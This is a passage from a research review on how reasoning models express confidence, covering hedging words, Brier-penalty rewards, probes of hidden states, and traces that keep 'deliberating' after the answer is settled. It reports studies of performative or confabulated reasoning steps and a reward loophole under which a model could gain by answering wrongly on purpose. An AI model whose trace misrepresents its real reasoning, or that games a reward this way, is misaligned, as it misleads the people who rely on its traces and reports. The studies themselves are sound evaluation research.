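| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |

When the models could choose any number to express their confidence, GLM-Z1 was more overconfident than GLM-4, but its confidence still ranked its answers better. Mei and colleagues also let models choose any number but measured only calibration, so their study would have missed this advantage in ranking. This suggests that users could offer the model a short list of named confidence levels and use its choice more to compare answers than as a literal probability.

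### Rewarding an honest number

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a lucky guess earns as much as a fact the model knows well, and admitting ignorance earns as little as a wrong answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. The model states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with its answer and receives:

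reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward works out to:

average reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model scores best by stating that probability. The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of being right, it scores 0.36 on average if it states 60% and about 0.24 if it states 95%. If it switched to an answer with a 30% chance and stated 30%, it would average only 0.09.

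With a logarithmic penalty for bad estimates, however, a model can score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model stated exactly 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty prevents this because it can never exceed 1.

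This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain, though. A guess with an honestly reported confidence of *p* earns *p*² on average, which is never below zero, so the model loses nothing by guessing. It learns to label its guesses, and the user still has to decide what to do with an answer that comes with 10% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from HotpotQA, which come with paragraphs to read. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the information it needed. They also tested the model on six other question sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

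| | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on the other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE on the other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on the other sets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model got 37% of HotpotQA answers wrong and had an ECE of 0.37. On the other datasets, it got 46% wrong and had an ECE of 0.46. A model that always stated 100% confidence would get these same ECEs and the same AUROC of 0.50. Although the model's accuracy on HotpotQA had risen by 23 points, its reported confidence had become useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

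The Brier penalty fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement was smaller on the other sets, and their averages mix recall with mathematics and science, so they don't show how well the method works on recalled facts alone. The trained model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. Damani and colleagues suggest this analysis could be one reason the method carries over to new questions, but the improvement could also come from the training process itself.

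### Copying the number from the model's internal state

Xi and colleagues worked on factual questions directly. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether an answer would be right from the state just before the model wrote it. Its estimates were far better calibrated than the confidence the model stated, but a user who sees only text can't run a probe. The researchers therefore trained the model to state the probe's estimate itself:

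1. Qwen3-14B wrote 20 traces for each TriviaQA training question, with a stated confidence for each answer.
2. The probe scored every trace, and its score replaced the stated confidence, including any figure mentioned in the reasoning.
3. A second model filtered out traces whose tone clashed with the new number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining traces.

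In one of these traces, the model named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The model wrote "I'm not 100% sure" and gave a confidence of 85%. The edit lowered the confidence to 66% but left the hedges unchanged, and the filter accepted the trace as consistent. "I'm not 100% sure" is vague enough to fit either number, which is one reason a hedge is hard to translate into a probability.

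The fine-tuned model did much better than the original, both on TriviaQA and on the three sets it had not trained on (NQ-open, EntityQuestions and SimpleQA Verified):

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled to match accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
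| Stated confidence, trace length, hesitations and token probabilities combined | 0.042 | 0.858 | 0.332 | 0.697 |
| Model trained on its share of correct attempts | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Model trained on the probe's estimates | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The second row shows the limits of correcting an overconfident number. Someone who knows how often Qwen3-14B is right when it states 90% confidence on TriviaQA can correct that number almost perfectly for other TriviaQA questions. The same correction leaves a large error on harder questions, because the model's accuracy when it states 90% is different there.

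The third row, which bears more directly on hedging, combines hesitation counts, trace length and token probabilities. The combined signal improved the ranking on TriviaQA, but on the other sets, which have less familiar questions, its AUROC was slightly lower than that of the stated confidence alone.

Fine-tuning improved calibration only when the researchers replaced the confidence stated in the traces. When they fine-tuned the model on its own traces with the original confidence, ECE stayed at 0.159 on TriviaQA and 0.522 elsewhere. Labels based on how often the model answered each question correctly, the kind that Jang and colleagues used for mathematics, helped less than the probe's estimates. Xi and colleagues think the model learns the probe's estimates more easily because they come from its own internal state.

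Training only the final confidence number can make it conflict with one stated during the reasoning, and a user who saw both might reasonably trust the wrong one. ConfTuner, another method in the comparison, trains only the final number and had the highest AUROC on the unfamiliar questions (0.815). In 28% of its responses that also stated a confidence level during the reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% after training on the probe's estimates.

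### Confidence in the question or in the answer

Like a hedge, a well-calibrated confidence score may reflect only how hard the question is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) showed this with a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They gave each question a random difficulty, which set the chance that an answer would be right. They then generated ten answers to each question and assigned all ten the same confidence, based only on the difficulty. This confidence had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, both better than R1-Distill-Qwen's scores on TriviaQA.

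Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence, including asking the model how confident it is, on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. Most of the methods gave similar scores to answers that meant different things. If a model gives two different birth dates for the same person, at least one is wrong, but its confidence may be about the same in both.

Xi and colleagues found a similar limit in their probe. When they compared only different answers to the same question, its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.650, lower than its AUROC across all questions on any of the four sets. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer. The probe and the model trained on it are therefore more useful for deciding which questions to look up than for choosing between two answers.

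Neither hedging nor checking can detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. In a multiple-choice test, researchers asked the model each question four times, with the options in a different order each time. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, every method they tested still gave that answer an average confidence of 65% or more.

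## Whether the words match the model's internal state

The wording of a reasoning trace only loosely follows the model's internal confidence. Models tend to reconsider more often before settling on an answer, but they keep writing "wait" and "but" afterward. To test this, researchers need a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on the wording, and the available measures often disagree.

### Three ways to estimate internal confidence

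Token probabilities are the easiest measure to obtain. At every position, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it is confident, in a narrow sense, when one token gets nearly all the probability. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used a method called DeepConf, which averages the negative logarithms of the five highest token probabilities. The average is high when one token dominates, because the other four then have tiny probabilities. The researchers divided this average by 8 and capped the result at 1.

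The result isn't a probability of being right. If one token has a probability of 96% and the other four have 1% each, the average is (0.04 + 4 × 4.605) / 5 = 3.69, which becomes 0.46. Five tokens at 20% each give 0.20. The method also measures certainty about the next word rather than the fact. A model that reliably recalls a birth date may still give similar probabilities to "born on" and "born in", and a wrong year becomes easy to predict once the model has written it three times.

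A probe reads a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes at each token. Xi and colleagues, for example, trained one on factual questions. Probes can find information that never appears in the text, but they may fail on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and they can't show whether the model uses that information.

Agreement among repeated continuations can be measured from the model's text alone. Gani and colleagues cut the trace just before each step they tested, had the model continue it ten times, and used a small judge model to count how many continuations were consistent with the original step. This measure can't detect an error that the model makes every time. All the continuations also start from the same text, so an early guess, such as 2005 in the Mylopoulos trace, can push them toward agreement.

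### A score for the match

Gani and colleagues compared internal confidence, *C*, with the decisiveness of the wording, *D*. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each step's decisiveness from 0 to 1. Its ratings agreed closely with people's ratings of short statements (a correlation of 0.88) and less closely for longer passages (0.63). The score for a step is:

*F* = 1 − |*D* − *C*|

The judge's instructions include the example "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France", with a decisiveness of about 0.69. The score would be 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 whether the model's internal confidence in that step were 0.95, which would make the wording too cautious, or 0.43, which would make it too bold.

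For the two models that the researchers studied in most detail, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 across five sets of questions. But a model can score 0.8 even when its wording contains no information about its internal confidence. For example, if its wording expresses a confidence of 0.7 at every step while its internal confidence alternates between 0.5 and 0.9, each step scores 0.8.

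Rank correlation avoids this problem because it measures whether the more decisive steps are also the more confident ones. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The step-level correlation between decisiveness and confidence depended heavily on the estimator:

| Estimate of internal confidence | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---|
| DeepConf (token probabilities) | 0.45 |
| RCC (token probabilities filtered through hidden states) | 0.21 |
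| Agreement among continuations | 0.16 |

RCC scores each step using the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It uses hidden states to select the tokens most related to the previous step, then blends each step's score with earlier ones. Gani and colleagues call RCC a probe, but it wasn't trained to predict correct answers, so the study doesn't test whether wording matches the signal that Xi and colleagues found.

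The higher correlation for DeepConf may arise partly because the same words affect both measures. Liu and colleagues, who shortened traces by blocking improbable uses of "wait", found that confirmatory re-checks tend to open with less probable words. A hedge or a check can therefore make a step's wording less decisive and also lower its token-based confidence, regardless of how certain the model is about the answer.

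Whether a model's wording appears too cautious or too bold can depend on the method used to estimate its confidence. On AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1-8B's average decisiveness was 0.83. Its average confidence was 0.91 when estimated with DeepConf, which would make its wording too cautious, but 0.76 with RCC and 0.73 with repeated continuations, which would make it too bold.

Wording that perfectly matched a model's internal state could still be unreliable. On Humanity's Last Exam, QwQ-32B got 11% of the questions right, while the three estimates of its confidence ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. Wording that faithfully expressed any of those levels would have overstated how often the model was right.

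### More hesitation without less confidence

To test the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on long mathematics and science traces from DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the results were as follows:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Median length in tokens | 800 → 7,300 | 800 → 8,100 |
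| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.96 → 0.58 |
| Confidence by DeepConf | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.91 → 0.82 |
| Confidence by RCC | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Match score, using RCC | 0.82 → 0.53 | 0.88 → 0.64 |

When the models learned to imitate R1's traces, their wording became much less decisive, but their internal confidence stayed high. This is some of the clearest evidence that hesitation can be a learned style. The comparison doesn't cover reinforcement learning, though. It also leaves out accuracy, so it can't show whether the more hesitant wording better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

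Other training can improve the match. Qwen3-8B had very high token-based confidence but cautious wording. A version of its base model trained on newer R1 traces had more decisive wording and lower internal confidence. Its match score on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.79, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. Reasoning training doesn't always worsen the match, but it doesn't improve it by itself.

Instructions also did little to improve the match between a model's words and its internal state. In earlier work on non-reasoning models, the most consistently useful prompt told the model that it was precisely aware of its own uncertainty and listed 17 phrases with a confidence level for each, such as "almost certain" for 92%. With reasoning models, this prompt and a simpler one left the average match almost unchanged under all three estimators. Accuracy was higher with the longer prompt in some cases.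 For example, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on AIME rose from 63% to 77%, while its RCC match score moved only from 0.79 to 0.78. Asking a reasoning model to hedge honestly may change its answers without making its hedges more informative.

### Finding the point where the answer settles

Confidence estimates score each step, but a reader may care more about whether the model has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the point where it does. They cut each trace after every sentence, inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, and added a phrase that made it answer immediately. They then recorded the answer and the probability the model gave it.

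The researchers placed the "commitment boundary" at the sentence that raised this probability most. If the probability after each successive sentence is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.90, the boundary is the fourth sentence, which raises it by 0.68. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged abruptly.

How early this happened depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often settled after 13–23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. These figures come from mathematics, logic and science questions that the models couldn't answer correctly without a reasoning trace, so the analysis would have excluded recall questions that a model can answer immediately.

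Scalena and colleagues then counted sentences with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words. Across three models, these words were about as common after the boundary as before it, and none became consistently more or less common. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing from "wait" at the start of a sentence about whether the model has already settled on its answer.

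The researchers call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. That conclusion is too strong, because they placed the boundary with hindsight. If a late re-check had overturned an answer, the jump to the new answer would often have been the largest rise, and the boundary would have moved there. The checks after the boundary are therefore mostly ones that found nothing to change, which doesn't show that they couldn't have changed the answer.

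Their second experiment shows that later text can still matter. They changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems by up to 5 and made the model answer again:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, numbers altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did far more damage, but the comparison is uneven. The model could still read the intact early reasoning when the researchers altered the later numbers, whereas they removed everything after the boundary when they altered the early ones. Even with the early reasoning intact, wrong numbers in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs at the higher level of damage. The model was therefore still using that text, although it normally contained nothing that would change the answer. Scalena and colleagues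 caution against treating the later text as useless, since it could affect the model's confidence or its replies to later questions.

Some of the extra length in a long trace comes from real changes of answer before the boundary, not from repetition. In many traces, the model would have given one or more other answers with fairly high confidence before reaching its final one. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's traces with such intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went directly to the final answer.

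### Steps written after the model has settled

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern inside the model. They used the logit lens, which passes a hidden state from partway through the network directly to the output stage, to see which token was already most likely. They treated the model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether that answer had yet appeared in the trace.

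Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. The researchers sorted the 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. They call 58.0% of them confabulated steps, in which the text still reads as deliberation but the internal signal hardly changes. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the answer a probability above 80% from the first step, then wrote more than 30 further steps.

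Two interventions support the claim that many confabulated steps contribute little. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged. Ending the trace at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than ending it at a random step, though this may be partly because confabulated steps come later, after more of the useful reasoning is done.

The exact percentages are less reliable. A trace counts as having reached the answer once the correct answer appears in its text, so a trace that only lists the options in a multiple-choice question can count too early. On MMLU-Pro, the most knowledge-heavy set, agreement was 90% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19% for the 14B version and 90% for the 32B version. Such large swings within one model family look more like a measurement problem than a change in how the models reason.

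The label "confabulated" also requires only that the signal stay nearly flat, even if it is low. About 85% of these steps occurred without the study's own sign of early commitment, in which the signal locks onto the answer at least two steps before the text gives it. Some may therefore come from models that were stuck rather than settled on an answer.

### What an added check changed

If later text often has no effect, prompting a model to check again might seem pointless. Li and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait, let me verify each step..." after the first solution and letting the model continue. They used only 40 questions from each set, and the largest reported effects were as follows:

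| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, graduate-level science | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, logical deduction | 27.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graduate-level science | 0% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, symbolic logic | 87.5% | 65% |

The gains in science are suspicious because Llama got none of the 40 questions right on its first pass, when random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Many of the first responses probably contained no usable answer, in which case the added text may have helped the models finish rather than find errors.

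In symbolic logic, Llama's right answers fell from 35 to 26, which fits the earlier calculation that a check can easily do harm when most answers are already right. Across all tasks, the average gain ranged from 0.7 points for Gemma 3 27B to 20 points for Qwen. An added check can therefore change many answers, but the changes aren't necessarily improvements.

### Signs of real doubt

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that some reconsideration reflects an unsettled answer. They trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b would eventually choose, using only the hidden states up to a given point in the trace. They compared the probes' predictions with those of a language model that read the trace up to the same point.

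On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often identify the final answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On harder science questions that require several steps, the probe and the reader improved at closer to the same pace. On one recall question, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe read one option from R1's hidden states with over 90% confidence from the beginning. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

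The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark three kinds of turning point in R1's traces on MMLU-Redux: reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest.

These rates differ by a factor of 2.25, which is too little to support the abstract's claim that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. If traces in both groups had the same average length, about 76% of turning points would come from the less confident group, which made up 59% of the traces. A turning point is thus a real but modest sign that the model's answer was uncertain at some stage.

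A turning point in the text is a much poorer sign of when the answer changed. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer and checked the ten steps around them. With R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on the science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, turning points tended to come before shifts. Changing the window size or the threshold altered the results considerably.

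The text of an individual trace can still closely match the model's internal state. On a Python question, R1 first favored an option that followed Python 2 rules. After its reasoning text switched to Python 3, the version the question concerned, the answer in the text and the answer read by the probe both changed. This self-correction recorded a real change in the hidden states, but a reader who saw only the text could not have distinguished it by tone alone from a "wait" that accompanied no such change.

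### A settled answer and a correct answer

The probe in *Reasoning Theater* predicts which answer the model will choose, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an answer is right. They split mathematics and logic traces into passages at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", marked each intermediate answer as right or wrong, and trained a small classifier to predict the mark from the hidden state at the end of each passage.

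For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03. Its signal appeared before the model had finished writing the answer and grew stronger near the end. The peak accuracy in that test was 79%, but always predicting "right" would have scored about 77%, because that share of the model's collected answers on MATH were right. The AUROC is better evidence that the probe could tell right answers from wrong ones.

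The signal was less dependable on other kinds of problems:

| Test questions for the probe trained on MATH | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| KnowLogic (logical reasoning) | 0.63 | 0.08 |

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model once the estimated chance that its answer was right passed 85%. This saved about 24% of the tokens, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Without this rule, the model kept checking answers even when its hidden states contained good evidence that they were right. "Know" in the paper's title is too strong if it implies that the model acts on this evidence, because the evidence was available to a classifier but did not reliably control how long the model continued.

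A model's growing confidence over a trace can't replace a probe of its internal state. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces at each tenth of their length and measured the probabilities of the answer options. As models read more of their own traces, they became more confident in both right and wrong answers. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on graduate-level science questions and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro. The later part of a trace raised accuracy, but the added confidence didn't make wrong answers easier to recognize.

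### Should anyone read a trace as thought?

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that treating traces as thoughts is dangerous because it misleads users about how models work and leads researchers to ask poor questions. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares traces to words that a person mumbles to jog their memory. The words may help the person remember something useful without describing how they remembered it.

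Much of the evidence supports the warning about tone. Fine-tuning on R1's traces made models sound hesitant without making them less confident. "Wait" was about as common after the answer had settled as before. Kambhampati's own lab found that a model could do as well on a formal reasoning task with incorrect or irrelevant traces as with correct ones.

The stronger claim, that the content hardly matters, fits less well with what Ballon and colleagues found. They replaced each model's trace with other text of the same length and made it answer:

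| Text the model read | Change in accuracy compared with no trace |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |
| A trace about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |

These results don't directly contradict those from Kambhampati's lab. That lab trained its model on the irrelevant traces, so the model could adapt to them, while Ballon and colleagues gave unfamiliar text to models that had already learned to use relevant traces. The content of the trace clearly matters when an existing reasoning model answers difficult multiple-choice questions. But it can affect the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it, which is closer to what Kambhampati and colleagues argue.

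Their view is most persuasive for recall. In tests by Gekhman and colleagues, filler gave Gemini most of the benefit of a real trace when it was scored on a single answer. The mumbling comparison also fits the list that helped Gemini name Nepal's tenth king. But Xi and colleagues found that hidden states contain information about whether a recalled fact is right, and turning points are more common when a model's answer is unsettled. Hedges can therefore carry some information about the model's internal state, though the signal is weak.

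Newer models might behave differently. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that some well-known criticisms of AI reasoning rest on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". Outside researchers can't easily test whether this is true of the words in a trace, because OpenAI hides the raw traces of its commercial models. All the experiments that compared traces with internal states used open models.

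## How to judge a recalled answer from its trace

A trace can give a reader good reason to doubt a recalled answer but rarely good reason to trust one, so it is mainly useful for identifying what to look up.

### The steps in order

1. Decide whether the model recalled the answer or derived it. A recalled date comes with no working for the reader to redo.
2. Find out whether the text is the full trace or a provider's summary. A summary may leave out hedges and repetition.
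3. For each check, ask whether it brought in a new fact or only repeated the claim. A new fact could also be false, but it can expose a contradiction, and the reader can look it up.
4. Note whether the wording became more certain without new evidence. If it did, ignore the later wording and go back to the first tentative version, because "maybe" can turn into "definitely" through repetition alone.
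5. Look for evidence outside the trace, and look harder if a wrong answer would be costly. Without tools, everything in the trace comes from the same parameters that produced the answer.

The fourth step applies to probabilities as well as words. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether texts were unsafe, and measured the probability of "unsafe" after every token of reasoning. For a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools, that probability rose from 9% to 99%, although the trace had only speculated that some viewers might be vulnerable to scams.

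The researchers found the same rise when they averaged over many false alarms, but some rise was inevitable because they had selected cases that ended in a confident mistake. A better test allowed a fine-tuned model to wrongly flag at most 1% of safe texts. At that limit, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it, because reasoning had made its mistakes nearly as confident as its correct judgments.

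### Two traces with the same wrong date

Suppose someone asks a model without search what year the lighthouse at Port Carrow was first lit. The lighthouse and the traces below are invented. The right answer is 1887, but both traces end with the answer 1878.

| Trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Hesitant | "Port Carrow, maybe the 1870s? I think 1878, but I'm not sure. It could be later. Perhaps 1878." |
| Certain | "I think it was 1878. Let me double-check: Port Carrow, 1878. Yes. Wait, let me verify the year. 1878 is right. Checking the harbor records once more, they give 1878. It was definitely 1878." |

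Both models recalled the year, and the reader can see both traces in full. A summary might have reduced each trace to "The model recalls that the lighthouse dates from 1878", which would hide the difference between them.

The hesitant trace contains no checks, and the three checks in the certain trace add no facts that a reader could use. The third cites harbor records that the model had no way to open. Both traces therefore offer the same evidence, a single unsupported year. The model only repeated that year between saying "I think" and "definitely", so the reader should trust the answer only as much as "I think" warrants.

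The three approvals are weaker evidence than they seem. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. If the model has those rates and gets 40% of such questions right, one approval multiplies the odds that its answer is right by 0.98/0.68, or 1.44, which raises the probability from 40% to 49%. Three independent approvals would raise it to 67%. But a model that has approved a wrong date once will probably approve it again, so the true probability is closer to 49%. An unprompted check may be even weaker evidence.

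### Looking the answer up

Looking up the answer is the best available check because a source can contradict the model's memory. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (*Calibrate-Then-Act*, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The model got 22.6% right from memory and 57.8% right when a program first retrieved text for it. It still got 42% wrong with retrieval, perhaps because the program found the wrong text or the model misread it. A person who opens a reliable page about Port Carrow and reads "1887" should do better.

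Ding and colleagues also give a rule for when a lookup is worthwhile. If a lookup reduces the value of a right answer by 10%, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right from memory is below 0.9 × 57.8%, or 52%. A reader who gives the Port Carrow answer a 49% chance of being right should look it up, while one who counted the three approvals separately and got 67% would wrongly skip the lookup. The rule treats a wrong answer as worthless but harmless, so anyone who could lose money or health through a mistake should look answers up more often.

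Letting the model decide whether to look up an answer is risky. Qwen3-8B looked up 97.7% of the questions with thinking off and 61.4% with thinking on, and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 50.1%. The experiment penalized lookups heavily, so making fewer of them improved the model's net score. But the researchers found that with thinking on, the model often answered without a lookup once it had produced a plausible candidate, and a plausible date like 1878 could have the same effect.

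### Asking again in a fresh session

A reader who has no source to check the answer against can ask the question several more times in new sessions, where the model can't see its earlier answers. If a detail such as a year changes between attempts, the model was probably guessing.

This method fails when the model has a consistent false belief. Suppose training left the model with a 95% chance of answering 1878. Ten fresh attempts will all give 1878 about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A thousand attempts would measure the 95% very precisely but would not help the reader find the correct answer, 1887, because agreement shows how often the model gives an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right.

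*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether resampling catches errors on trivia questions. The researchers sampled 15 extra answers per question and called an error self-consistent if all of them matched the original. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between samples, had an AUROC of 0.91–0.92 for errors that varied but 0.44–0.52 for self-consistent ones. The low score is almost guaranteed, because the samples for self-consistent errors agree by definition. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones, so resampling may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

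Newer models show the same weakness. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and sampled three extra answers for each. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong and repeated its mistake in all three extra answers for four of them. Claude got eight wrong and repeated its mistake in all three for two. Agreement between answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for the confidence the models stated with their answers. Three samples allow only four levels of agreement, which causes many ties, so more samples might have narrowed the gap.

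Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, took 50 samples per question from five commercial models. They chose the most common answer in one half of the samples and measured its frequency in the other half, since the half that selects a winner tends to exaggerate its lead. These are their results on SimpleQA:

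| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.512 |

Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence for every model except Claude, whose most common answer made up 83.5% of its samples on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the researchers counted a missing confidence statement as 100%. They also measured only calibration, so their results don't conflict with the AUROCs that Meyer and colleagues found.

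Asking a different model is a better check than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. If the second model gives a different answer, the reader has reason to check a source. Even if the two agree, both may have learned the same mistake from the same website.

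### Asking for a probability and correcting it

A reader can also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage and correct that figure using questions with known answers. Suppose the model answers 200 questions about when buildings opened, states 90% confidence for 120 of them and gets 54 of those right. Its accuracy at a stated 90% is then about 45% for this kind of question, so if it states 90% for Port Carrow, the reader has good reason to look the date up.

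Correcting a model's stated confidence using its measured accuracy can work very well for the average level of confidence. Ding and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits accuracy to stated confidence so that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected value. On PopQA, it cut Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029.

The correction can't separate answers that the model rated equally. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models from several families gave high confidence ratings to wrong answers on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and ratings of almost zero when they said they didn't know. The ratings therefore added little information beyond whether the model gave an answer or said it didn't know.

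The wording of the request for confidence has to stay the same too. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in different but equivalent words, the confidence scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4–9% of the answers crossed an 80% cutoff. The practice questions should also match the real ones in difficulty, because Xi and colleagues found that a correction learned on easy trivia left a large error on harder questions.

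### Testing hedges on one's own model

A test with a few hundred questions can show how a particular model hedges on a particular kind of question, which published figures don't. The test should use questions that have known answers and resemble those the model will get in ordinary use, with the same model version, effort setting, prompt and form of trace. It's best to decide what counts as a hedge before seeing which answers are right.

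The answer key needs checking as well. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, automatic grading marked four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Claude's as wrong. One entry in the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. The researchers corrected these mistakes and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries, which reduced DeepSeek's errors from 14 to nine. They re-examined only answers marked wrong, so the corrections could only raise the measured accuracy. Someone running a test should also re-examine a sample of the answers marked right.

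The results fit in a small table. In this invented example, a model answers 200 questions:

| | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 60 | 33 | 55% | 42–67% |
| Without a hedge | 140 | 49 | 35% | 28–43% |

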